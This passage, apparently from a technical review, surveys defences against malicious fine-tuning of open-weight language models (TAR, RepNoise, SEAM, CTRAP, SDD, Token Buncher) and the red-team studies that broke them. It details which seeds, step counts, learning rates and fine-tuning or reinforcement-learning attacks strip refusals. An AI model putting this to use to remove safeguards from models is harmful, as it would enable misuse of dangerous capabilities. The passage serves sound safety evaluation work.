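Qi and colleagues downloaded the models that the two groups had released and reran the original tests with the original code and data, changing only the order of the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning usually goes through its examples in a random order set by a number called the seed. Rosati and colleagues' code had turned this shuffling off so that every run was identical. Qi and colleagues turned it on and ran each test with five different seeds.

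For RepNoise, the originally reported scores fell within the range of the new ones, but in the stronger tests, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. Qi and colleagues found the same with TAR when they repeated three biosecurity attacks. Two of these had originally failed completely, and the third had brought the score to about 45%. Each of the three now passed 60% in at least one of the five runs, compared with about 71% for the original Llama model. Both groups had reported their results accurately, but their published figures came from favourable orderings. An adversary who fails with one ordering can try another, so a defence that breaks once in five attempts is not much of an obstacle.

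Qi and colleagues also replaced each group's own fine-tuning program with a standard one. The attacks on both models became more reliable, and RepNoise no longer gave any visible protection. A minor change to the training schedule consistently brought TAR's biosecurity score back up, without noticeably more computation. They also found that three quarters of the questions in RepNoise's harmfulness test had appeared in its training data, but separating the two sets did not change the result.

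The first public TAR model also had a weakness that could be exploited without fine-tuning. It scored about 25% on biosecurity questions given as plain text, but over 45% when the questions were in Llama's chat format and someone read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to the training text meant to preserve general abilities, which contained a good deal of the biology that the model was supposed to lose. They cleaned the data and trained a second version, which didn't have this weakness.

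They also found an explanation for the variation between seeds. A software library had been overriding the seeds they set, so their tests had used only orderings that had also occurred in TAR's own training. Corrected tests showed that protection was fairly steady for 500 steps of fine-tuning but varied widely at 1,000. The first abstract, in August 2024, had described safeguards that adversaries couldn't remove "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and the paper had reported attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, "thousands" became "hundreds". The average biosecurity score after attacks also rose slightly, from 31.3% to 35.2%, with each figure now averaged over three seeds.

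This settles part of the disagreement. Both groups now agree that TAR is unreliable at 1,000 steps, the length of Qi and colleagues' repetitions. At 500 steps, the revised averages still hold, as do the results of the six successful attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues deserve credit for correcting the claim, but the corrected claim is much weaker, because going from 500 steps to 1,000 only doubles the computation.

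### Hidden or removed

Both methods were originally presented as ways of removing something from the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still places RepNoise among defences that work by eliminating harmful representations. That is a fair description of its aim, but Qi and colleagues doubt that RepNoise eliminates those representations.

If a model no longer contains some piece of knowledge, training it on text without that knowledge can't bring it back. To test for this, the researchers fine-tuned the TAR model only on text covering knowledge its makers had meant it to keep, and its biosecurity score recovered most of the way to the original. They also fine-tuned the RepNoise model on a small set of harmless examples, and it went back to answering harmful questions. In both cases the ability must have been in the weights all along, in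 a form the model couldn't use until further training uncovered it.

One possible weakness of the TAR result is that Tamirisa and colleagues used another language model to sort biology texts into those to forget and those to keep, and it may have missorted a few relevant passages. But a few passages probably couldn't teach a model so much expert biology in one short run. The RepNoise result shows that harmful behaviour returned, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge. Answering a harmful question takes mostly the same skills as answering a harmless one, so it's not obvious what RepNoise could have removed without damaging the model's ability to do both.

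Rosati and colleagues had offered evidence that RepNoise removes information about harmful content. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether the model was reading something harmful, and it was less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original. Harmful fine-tuning didn't restore its accuracy. But these results show only that this kind of classifier had trouble finding the information. A network with billions of weights can store it in ways that such a classifier would miss.

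The same thing happens in image models. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made classifiers forget particular training examples, and accuracy on those examples fell to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining examples brought it back to nearly 100%. Because they controlled exactly which examples the classifier saw, stray data can't explain the recovery.

Qi and colleagues also suggest how TAR works when it succeeds. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the first few steps of fine-tuning produced extremely large gradients, and the loss jumped. They suspect that these oversized steps wreck the model before it can relearn anything. The protection vanished in runs without this early instability. This fits Tamirisa and colleagues' own observation that where TAR kept the blocked score low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects was low as well. TAR was designed to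 guard one body of knowledge, but it seems to produce something closer to a self-destructive model, which harmful fine-tuning damages as a whole.

Tamirisa and colleagues don't regard it as a fault if an attack leaves the model less useful, because keeping it useful is the attacker's problem. But they warn that an honest user whose data happens to include some of the blocked material could also end up with a poor model.

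### Damage to ordinary abilities

Cleaning the training data led the second TAR model to answer fewer biosecurity questions in chat format, but it also made the model much worse at answering harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 such questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and the model often replied with strings of unrelated word fragments. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for another language model to predict. The original Llama's answers averaged 3.8, the first TAR model's 5.0, and the second's 16.4.

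The damage went well beyond biology. The table compares the original Llama with the second TAR model, each with whichever of two prompt formats suited it better.

| Test | Original | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU), % correct | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH), % correct | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval), % correct | 54.7 | 21.1 |
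| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench), % | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI), % | 4.3 | 18.8 |

Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability in this experiment with MMLU, where the loss looks tolerable, but the MMLU score overstates how usable the model is. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so the researchers only have to compare the probabilities of four letters. To solve a mathematics problem, a model has to write several coherent sentences in a row, and the TAR model frequently couldn't.

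The last two rows concern safety. Training against one kind of harm made the model more willing to help with others, probably because it undid some of the original refusal training. The first TAR model was even worse, answering 58.3% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. A developer who used TAR to guard against biological weapons would therefore need to restore the model's refusals afterwards, then check that doing so hadn't weakened the biological safeguard.

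### What a limited safeguard could still be worth

Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may make attacks harder in some cases, even when a determined person gets through. Tamirisa and colleagues similarly write in the final version of their paper that TAR "raises the initial costs for adversaries" but that people can eventually get around it. The team sees TAR as a supplement to other measures.

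It is hard to say how much harder TAR makes an attack. The older safeguard was overcome in fewer than 20 training steps, while attacks on TAR still failed after 1,000, and some of the people who would like to misuse a model will give up after a few failures. But even 1,000 steps is little work compared with training a model, and many hobbyists would start with the parameter-efficient technique that defeated TAR. For an eight-billion-weight model, TAR probably adds more to the time an attacker needs than to the money.

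Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly what a safeguard resists, as makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and people understand that it can still be opened. Precision matters because the claims reach people who can't check them. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that developers who release easily altered models might be liable for negligence. If courts or regulators come to expect tamper-resistant safeguards, an optimistic average could be mistaken for proof of reasonable care.

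Protection against accidents is a more modest goal, and there is some evidence that TAR achieves it. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the blocked subject rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The evidence for RepNoise is mixed. Rosati and colleagues found that training on their five harmless writing tasks didn't make the model more harmful, but training on Qi and colleagues' harmless examples did. Earlier researchers had assembled those examples to show how innocent-looking data can weaken a model's safety training, so an ordinary user would be unlikely to hit on such a set by chance. A developer worried mainly about accidents could reasonably give more weight to Rosati and colleagues' result, at least until someone tests a wider range of everyday data.

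## Language models trained to collapse under harmful fine-tuning

Attacks on TAR models did wider damage to the models as a side effect, and several groups have since tried to cause such damage on purpose. They accept that someone may fine-tune a released model on harmful examples, so they choose its weights to make this training also ruin its general abilities. After the attack, the model may no longer refuse harmful requests, but it can't write useful answers to them.

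*A Few Steps Further* (2026) sorts fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning into two strategies and calls the one in this section self-destruction. The other, anchoring, tries to keep the model from learning the harmful behaviour at all. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of anchoring that looks for weights around which the loss on harmful examples is nearly flat. One training step with a small step size η lowers a loss by about η‖∇L‖², so if the harmful gradient is a tenth as long, each step of harmful fine-tuning makes a hundredth of the progress.

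If someone trains an anchored model for long enough to overcome the defence, they get a model that is both harmful and fully capable. With a self-destructive model, extra harmful training should instead leave the attacker with a less capable model.

### Gradients that point in opposite directions

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, pursue this idea with a method called SEAM. A model has one gradient for its loss on harmful examples and another for its loss on harmless ones. SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions. It measures their alignment by cosine similarity,

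cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a is the harmful gradient, b is the harmless one, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. The result is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for exact opposites.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.8, 0.6). Both gradients have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.8. An attacker who takes a small step of size s down the harmful loss changes the weights by (−s, 0). The harmful loss falls by about s. The change in the harmless loss is approximately

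b · (−s, 0) = (−0.8)(−s) + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8s

so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks almost as fast as it gets better at harmful ones. If b had been (0.8, 0.6), the same step would have lowered the harmless loss by 0.8s, and harmful training would have improved the model's ordinary performance too.

Conversely, an honest user who takes a step of size s down the harmless loss changes the weights by (0.8s, −0.6s), which raises the harmful loss by 0.8s. Ordinary fine-tuning should therefore push the model away from harmful behaviour, if it affects that behaviour at all.

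This arithmetic holds only for small steps, because both gradients change as the weights move. For the model to collapse, the gradients must stay opposed during much of the attacker's fine-tuning, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

### The three parts of SEAM's loss

SEAM minimises

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · L_oppose

where α and β set how much the second and third parts count.

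L_oppose is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Lowering it turns them against each other, which sets the trap.

L_unlearn is the negative of the model's loss on harmful answers, so minimising it makes the model worse at producing them. MLAC and RepNoise have similar terms. In SEAM, the term's main purpose is to prolong the attack, because a few steps against the harmless gradient might do too little damage to matter, and an attacker who starts further from the goal has to take more of them. Because the loss on harmful answers has no upper limit, Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm to slow its growth.

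L_refuse is the ordinary training loss on refusals that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in response to the same harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues call this the utility preservation loss, although it includes no harmless tasks. They found that it preserved general abilities better than training on harmless text did. They attribute this to the loss counteracting the unlearning term on the same prompts where that term does damage.

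L_oppose is difficult to minimise because it depends on gradients, so the training program needs to know how those gradients would change if the weights changed. A full answer is a table with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with seven billion weights, the table would have about 49 quintillion entries. But the program needs only the table's effect in one direction v, which it can estimate from two gradients:

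Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

Here H is the table, g is a gradient and ε is a very small number. The program shifts the weights slightly, calculates the gradient again and measures how much it changed. A smaller ε makes the approximation more accurate until rounding errors become too large. In tests, values of ε much too large or too small either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the trap. Even with this shortcut, the term roughly tripled SEAM's training time.

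### Attacks on Llama-2-7B

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the chat version of Meta's Llama-2-7B on 4,000 harmful questions and answers and 4,000 harmless examples. The harmful ones came from BeaverTails, a public collection covering 14 categories of harm. To measure capability, they averaged the model's scores on four mostly multiple-choice tests, on which guessing gets about 25%. The average was 51.6% before the defence and 50.8% after it. The protected model also learned four harmless tasks about as well as the original, scoring 1.5 points lower on school mathematics and 3.3 points higher on general instructions.

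They then fine-tuned both models on harmful examples that SEAM hadn't used, in five attacks of increasing strength. Harmfulness in this table is the average score, from 0 to 100, that an automatic classifier gave the models' answers. Capability is in percent.

| Attack | Harmfulness, ordinary | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, ordinary | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
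| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The ordinary model became very harmful and kept almost all of its capability. The SEAM model gave attackers nothing useful at any attack strength. Under the weaker attacks it mostly kept refusing in fluent English, and under the two strongest its capability fell nearly to the level of guessing. One sample answer after attack 4 was a long string of words such as "to", "the" and "you", mixed with punctuation.

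These figures are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds, and the results varied little between runs. This is reassuring because Qi and colleagues found that TAR's protection depended on the order of the training examples. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the answers, in case the classifier was relying on superficial signs such as an opening "yes". GPT-4o rated at most 2% of the SEAM model's answers as harmful after any of the five attacks.

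A collapsed model is also hard to repair. Wang and colleagues trained one on 10,000 examples, using 50 times as much computation as the original attack, and its capability score rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. They suggest that a full repair might take as much computation as training a model from scratch. An attacker can still go back to the original file, but making the model harmful and then restoring its abilities looks impractical.

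### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues removed each part of the loss in turn. Without L_refuse, the model scored close to chance even before it was attacked. Without L_unlearn, attacks reduced its capability less, as one would expect if the term works by prolonging attacks. Without L_oppose, the model kept most of its capability after the attacks, so the opposed gradients seem to cause the collapse.

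Reducing the weight of L_oppose to a hundredth of its usual value had a similar effect. Attack 4 then produced a model with a harmfulness of 67.5 and a capability of 47.3%, which is what an attacker wants. The other two parts of SEAM evidently can't withstand a strong attack by themselves.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the gradients from 100 batches of harmful examples and 100 batches of harmless ones. The two groups overlapped in the ordinary model but pointed in opposing directions, more than 90 degrees apart, in the SEAM model. The plot shows only two dimensions out of millions. It leaves out the dimension along which the gradients varied most, because harmful and harmless examples differ there in every model. The plot therefore illustrates the mechanism, but the tests with parts removed are stronger evidence for it.

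### Unfamiliar harms and other models

Wang and colleagues also trained a SEAM model on seven of the BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. Under the four stronger attacks, its harmfulness was between 0 and 1.5, and its capability fell as before, to 26.6% under the strongest. The trap doesn't seem to require training on the particular kind of harm used in the attack.

The weakest attack did better, raising the model's harmfulness to 11.7 and leaving its capability at 49.7%. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its capability is above 30%, so by their standard this attack succeeded. The success was modest, since the same attack raised the ordinary model's harmfulness to 27.1. A more serious reason for doubt is that all 14 categories come from one collection, with questions and answers in much the same style. RepNoise passed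 a similar test but failed against a different collection.

Tests on four other models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, gave broadly similar results, with a few exceptions. One attack left the protected Llama model with three billion weights at a harmfulness of 17.5 and a capability of 40.4%. Another left the eight-billion-weight version at 12.6 and 35.5%. Both results cross Wang and colleagues' threshold, although the unprotected versions reached a harmfulness of about 78 under the same attacks. The defence also lowered the eight-billion-weight model's capability more before any attack, from 61.5% to 55.2%.

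SEAM reacts only to changes that lower the harmful loss in the way fine-tuning does. It gave almost no protection against a known technique that edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. The technique succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with the SEAM model and 99% with the ordinary model. Training the SEAM model on more varied refusals reduced its figure to 36%, so ordinary safety training can provide some of the protection that SEAM lacks.

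SEAM held up in several tests designed with its mechanism in mind, including one in which the attacker tried to preserve the model's general abilities during harmful training. But Wang and colleagues didn't test attacks that pursue one specific harmful task while keeping the model capable, which they leave for future work. This seems the most important of their stated limits, because a person with a particular harm in mind doesn't need the model to be harmful in every way. They also haven't tested SEAM on very large models, and it needs a set of harmless examples that represents the abilities it is supposed to destroy. Replacing their general-purpose set with mathematics problems made little difference, which suggests this requirement is easy to meet.

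### CTRAP and the word "error"

SEAM makes harmful training destructive without specifying how the ruined model should behave. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) specifies this behavior in advance. Its collapse trap trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning makes it repeat the word "error", whatever the user asks.

Yi and colleagues argue that removing harmful knowledge can't protect a model that is good at learning. In their tests, models protected by RepNoise and another removal method resisted at first, but after about 400 steps of harmful fine-tuning they were about as harmful as an unprotected model. Yi and colleagues conclude that the attacker exploits the model's general ability to learn, so a defence has to take that ability away.

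Their collapse loss C is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to "error" as the next word fragment in ordinary conversation. If p is 0.01, that fragment contributes 4.6 to the average. If p is 0.99, it contributes only 0.01. In simplified notation, CTRAP minimises

L_safe(θ) + λ · C(θ − α∇L_harm(θ))

The first part is the ordinary loss on safe and helpful answers, measured at the model's actual weights. The second part is the collapse loss, measured at the weights the model would have after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. Training therefore favors a model that behaves normally at its current weights but would start saying "error" if harmful fine-tuning changed them. CTRAP simulates only one such step, far fewer than TAR, and relies on the effect building up over a real attack.

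Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP to defend against a less powerful attacker than Wang and colleagues considered. It is meant for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, where the attacker can supply examples but can't choose how the training works. They fine-tuned protected models on between 100 and 500 harmful examples and used a moderation program to count harmful responses. For Google's Gemma2-9B, an average of 5.2% of responses were harmful, compared with 39.4% without protection and 32.0% with the best of the other defences they tested. In the sample answers, the protected model wrote a few normal words and then repeated "error" to the end.

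The result on Llama-2-7B was weaker. With 300 harmful examples, only 2.7% of the responses were harmful, but this rose to 12.8% with 400 examples and 30.7% with 500. The unprotected model reached 52.6%. This kind of trap is supposed to work better as the attack goes on, so it is a bad sign that the defence weakened with more harmful data. This may be because the model moves out of the region that the single simulated step prepared.

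The protection had little effect on harmless fine-tuning. Across three harmless tasks, protected models scored on average 0.7 points higher than ordinary ones on the first, 0.7 lower on the second and the same on the third. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their safety training took 2.8 times as long as usual, though a developer has to do it only once. They also warn that λ and α need careful tuning. With 100 harmful examples, the best values kept harmful responses to 2.2%, while poor ones resulted in 12.2%, close to the 13.0% for an unprotected Llama-2 model.

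### SDD and good answers to the wrong question

SDD, short for self-degraded defence, is much simpler to train because it uses ordinary fine-tuning, without a simulated attack (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *SDD*, 2025). The training data pairs each of 8,000 harmful requests with a well-written answer to an unrelated question. In one of the paper's examples, a request for ways to cyberbully a child gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A program checks each pair and replaces any answer that happens to be relevant.

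Harmful fine-tuning has to make a harmful answer more likely than the model's original answer. In an SDD model, the original answer is good general-purpose writing that is irrelevant to the harmful request. Chen and colleagues reason that making it less likely will also damage the model's ability to write well about anything else. The attacker's attempt to replace these irrelevant answers therefore triggers the collapse, a general loss of the ability to follow instructions.

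The SDD paper supports this with a theorem that harmful fine-tuning can, under some conditions, lower general accuracy in a simplified model of a neural network. The theorem doesn't prove that SDD creates those conditions in a real language model, or that a model pushed away from good answers to harmful prompts must also lose its good answers to harmless ones. The evidence for SDD is therefore mostly experimental.

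Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. None of the SDD model's answers received the highest harmfulness score, compared with 50% to 80% of the ordinary model's. They point out that this doesn't mean every answer was harmless. SDD was less effective on the version of Llama-2-7B without Meta's safety training, where 15% to 21% of answers still received the highest score, compared with 43% to 57% without SDD.

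The next table gives the chat model's accuracy in percent on two multiple-choice tests of general ability.

| Model | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.4 | 33.4 |
| SDD | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| SDD after harmless fine-tuning | 49.1 | 35.0 |
| SDD after harmful fine-tuning | 29.3 | 13.8 |

The drop in the last row is what SDD's designers wanted, but the comparison lacks an ordinary model put through the same harmful fine-tuning, so one can't be sure how much of the drop came from SDD rather than the attack. Wang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning barely affected an ordinary Llama-2 model's capability, which suggests that SDD probably caused most of the drop.

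The limitation Chen and colleagues emphasise is that, even before any attack, the model responds to a dangerous question with a pleasant answer about something else, without explanation. They made a second version whose responses begin with a refusal and a notice that the answer that follows is irrational, and it resisted harmful fine-tuning about as well. They admit that this is still an odd way to decline a request.

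### Token Buncher and reinforcement learning

The main tests of SEAM, CTRAP and SDD all used supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies harmful answers for the model to copy. Reinforcement learning needs only questions and a program that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful reinforcement learning made three fairly small models more harmful than supervised fine-tuning did, with less damage to their general abilities. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning when it tested how harmful someone could make gpt-oss.

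Token Buncher tries to leave reinforcement learning with nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning typically compares each answer's score with the average for its group. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, so training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If the model writes the same answer four times, every score equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that the length of the gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the model's entropy.

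Feng and colleagues train the model to have very low entropy on harmful prompts, so that it gives almost the same refusal every time. TAR does the opposite and keeps entropy high after an attack. Minimising entropy on a set of known harmful prompts had a limited effect. After harmful reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5-7B model protected this way still gave harmful answers to 42.5% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 78.6% for an unprotected one. The model had become predictable on familiar prompts but not on all of the attacker's. Feng and colleagues got much better results by also using reinforcement learning for the defence, with low entropy as the reward, because the model then trains on a wide range of its own answers. A penalty keeps its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

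Low entropy makes the attack harder, and a second part of the defense, the Token Noiser, causes the collapse. When a model is almost certain to begin with a refusal, harmful continuations have tiny probabilities, but they may still rank above nonsense. If an attack makes the refusal less likely, they can quickly become the most likely outputs. The Token Noiser trains the model to spread about 1% of the probability at random over all the alternatives to the refusal, which hardly affects normal use. An attack that shifts probability away from the refusal then amplifies this noise, and the model outputs gibberish.

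Feng and colleagues ran earlier defences themselves and compared them with Token Buncher. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The first two columns give general ability before any attack, measured on school mathematics (GSM8K) and a harder version of MMLU. The last two give results after harmful reinforcement learning. "Expert questions" are WMDP questions that Feng and colleagues rewrote to include an openly malicious purpose.

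| Defence | Mathematics, before | MMLU-Pro, before | Harmful requests answered, after | Expert questions correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 57.2 | 78.6 | 65.4 |
| RepNoise | 77.0 | 50.2 | 75.4 | 62.3 |
| CTRAP | 60.2 | 27.6 | 68.7 | 53.4 |
| SEAM | 36.4 | 47.1 | 71.9 | 53.3 |
| Token Buncher | 87.6 | 56.1 | 0.3 | 8.0 |

Token Buncher was the only defence that worked. With it, no more than 2% of the models' answers to harmful requests were harmful, across three models and four kinds of reinforcement learning. The other defences were designed for supervised fine-tuning, so their failure here isn't very surprising.

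SEAM's mathematics score is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues reported that SEAM lowered the same model's capability by only 2.6 points, from 65.9% to 63.3%, but in Feng and colleagues' test the model lost 53 points in mathematics before any attack. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues tuned SEAM's training for each model, while Feng and colleagues used default settings for SEAM, a rival to their own method. Another is that Wang and colleagues' capability score relies on multiple-choice tests, which had also missed much of the damage TAR did to mathematics. Wang and colleagues did test mathematics on Llama-2, where SEAM lowered the score by only 1.5 points, but they first trained the model further on mathematics problems, which could have repaired some of the damage. Developers considering SEAM should check how well the protected model writes out full solutions.

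Token Buncher is weaker against requests that differ from its training data. When the attack used prompts based on invented scenarios and role-play, about 14% of the model's answers in the later tests were harmful. Feng and colleagues added a small share of such prompts to the defence's training, and the figure fell to 0.5% or less. This fix is practical for developers who know which kinds of prompt to include.

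Feng and colleagues designed Token Buncher to defend against harmful reinforcement learning, so an attacker could switch to supervised fine-tuning. To cover both, they added SEAM's self-destructive loss to a model that already had Token Buncher. Even a small amount of harmful supervised training then severely damaged the model's general abilities. They concede that an attacker who accepts this damage can still get answers with a harmful tone, and that their method is a first attempt and not a "silver bullet".

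## How long protection in the weights lasts

The self-destructive designs did well in their developers' own tests but much worse in Feng and colleagues' comparison, where a different kind of attack defeated all but one. Researchers can learn how long any of these protections lasts only by attacking several in the same way, trying hard to break each one, and continuing past the point where the developers stopped. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026.

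### Searching for the worst case

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence, each released by that defence's developers. One of the defences was TAR. Two others, circuit breaking and its refinement CRL, disrupt the activations a model produces on harmful text. The last two, LAT and ReFAT, train a model to keep refusing while the training program disturbs its activations.

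The researchers tampered with every model in nine ways. Two were harmless fine-tuning, which imitates accidental tampering. Six were harmful fine-tuning, and one disturbed the activations while the model ran, without changing the weights. For each kind of fine-tuning, a search program tried 40 combinations of training settings on each model. The researchers measured harmfulness with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

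From each search, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result in which the model had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Without this limit, the search would sometimes have picked a model that sounded harmful but could do very little. For example, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro after tampering. The limit also makes the test fair for self-destructive designs, because an attack that makes the model collapse counts as a failed attack.

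Each of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models seem no safer. In a smaller set of tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that brought the eight-billion-weight version to 0.83.

TAR was the only one of the five defences that clearly lowered the worst result, by 0.12 from the undefended Llama model's 0.88. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Because the 10% cap applies to each model's own starting score, a successful attack on TAR produces a harmful model that is still very weak. TAR therefore protects somewhat better than its harmfulness score suggests,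 but mainly because the model was already weak before the attack.

CRL kept the original model's capability. It gave some protection against accidental harm, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious tampering both averaged 0.85, so CRL did not protect against an attacker.

A few released models might not represent their methods well, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, with the original papers' default settings. Four, including SDD, left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and average harmfulness still ended at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on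 one model and had no effect on the other two.

The SDD result matters most for self-destructive models. Harmful fine-tuning is supposed to ruin an SDD model's general abilities, but the search found attacks that made the model harmful while preserving at least 90% of its capability. SDD's developers worked with Llama-2, and their settings may not suit newer models. Even so, a model that loses its abilities under one fixed attack can evidently keep most of them under another that a search program finds in 40 tries.

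Some of these defences were designed for a weaker attacker, such as a customer who slips a little harmful data into a fine-tuning service. The researchers tried a much shorter attack in which only 2% of the examples were harmful, and tuned two defences against it. One of them, Booster, trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. It lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The other, a version of TAR, lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength attack, every tuned version had a harmfulness of 0.82 or higher. A company that controls how its customers fine-tune could still find such defences useful, but someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to stop at the weaker attack.

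*TamperBench* tested only refusals, so its results don't cover models that lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place. It also left out SEAM, CTRAP and Token Buncher.

### Training for longer

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues tested a simpler change than searching over many settings. They continued the same harmful fine-tuning for longer. They expected this to work because of how the defences represent an attacker. They sorted fifteen defences into anchoring and self-destruction, and also by what the developer's training program guards against.

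| What the training guards against | Examples | Where the protection applies |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the weights or activations up to a set size | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | Changes no larger than that |
| Use of the information in activations on harmful text | RepNoise | The activations the model had during the defence's training |
| A short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Attacks about as long as the simulated one |
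| Harmful progress without damage to other abilities | SEAM, SDD | Weights at which progress and damage still go together |

The first row is the easiest to put into symbols. In simplified form, the developer minimises

max L(θ + δ), for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

where L is the loss on safe and useful answers, δ is a shift in the weights and ρ is the largest shift considered. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and each step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.01 in roughly the same direction. After 50 steps the weights leave the protected region, and the defence's training gives no reason to expect safe behaviour beyond it.

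A developer could choose a larger ρ or simulate a longer attack, but has to settle on some limit before release. Once the weights are public, an attacker can train past that limit. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a developer can't protect a model by out-training the attacker, and that a durable defence must hold at training lengths beyond those used to build and test it.

By this argument, protection is not guaranteed outside the region, but it may still hold there. MLAC trained against 16 simulated attack steps and withstood real attacks of up to 1,000 steps, though only on a miniature model. Experiments are needed to determine how far protection extends beyond the simulated attack.

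Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to each of four models with seven or eight billion weights. CTRAP and SDD are self-destructive designs, while Booster, Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning are anchoring designs. Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations. VAA disturbs the weights and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. SAM-unlearning suppresses harmful answers under small changes to the weights. The researchers then fine-tuned every protected model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, going through the examples three times and testing the model at 21 points during training. Harmfulness is again measured by the StrongREJECT score.

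In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six protected models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at the same stage as in the undefended model, so the defences often didn't cause much delay.

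The table shows four of the runs that went differently, all at the highest learning rate. Capability is the percentage of correct answers on 600 questions from four standard tests.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 45.1 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 57.4 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241 | 45.5 | 25.5 |
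| Zephyr, VAA | 0.069 or less | 42.5 | 37.8 |

The Vaccine run is the worst case for a developer, because the attacker ended up with a more harmful and more capable model. With CTRAP on Zephyr, an open chat model, capability fell by only seven points. A model that repeated "error" to every request could not have scored 0.521 for harmfulness, so CTRAP can't have worked as intended. In its developers' own tests, CTRAP's protection had already weakened as the number of harmful examples grew.

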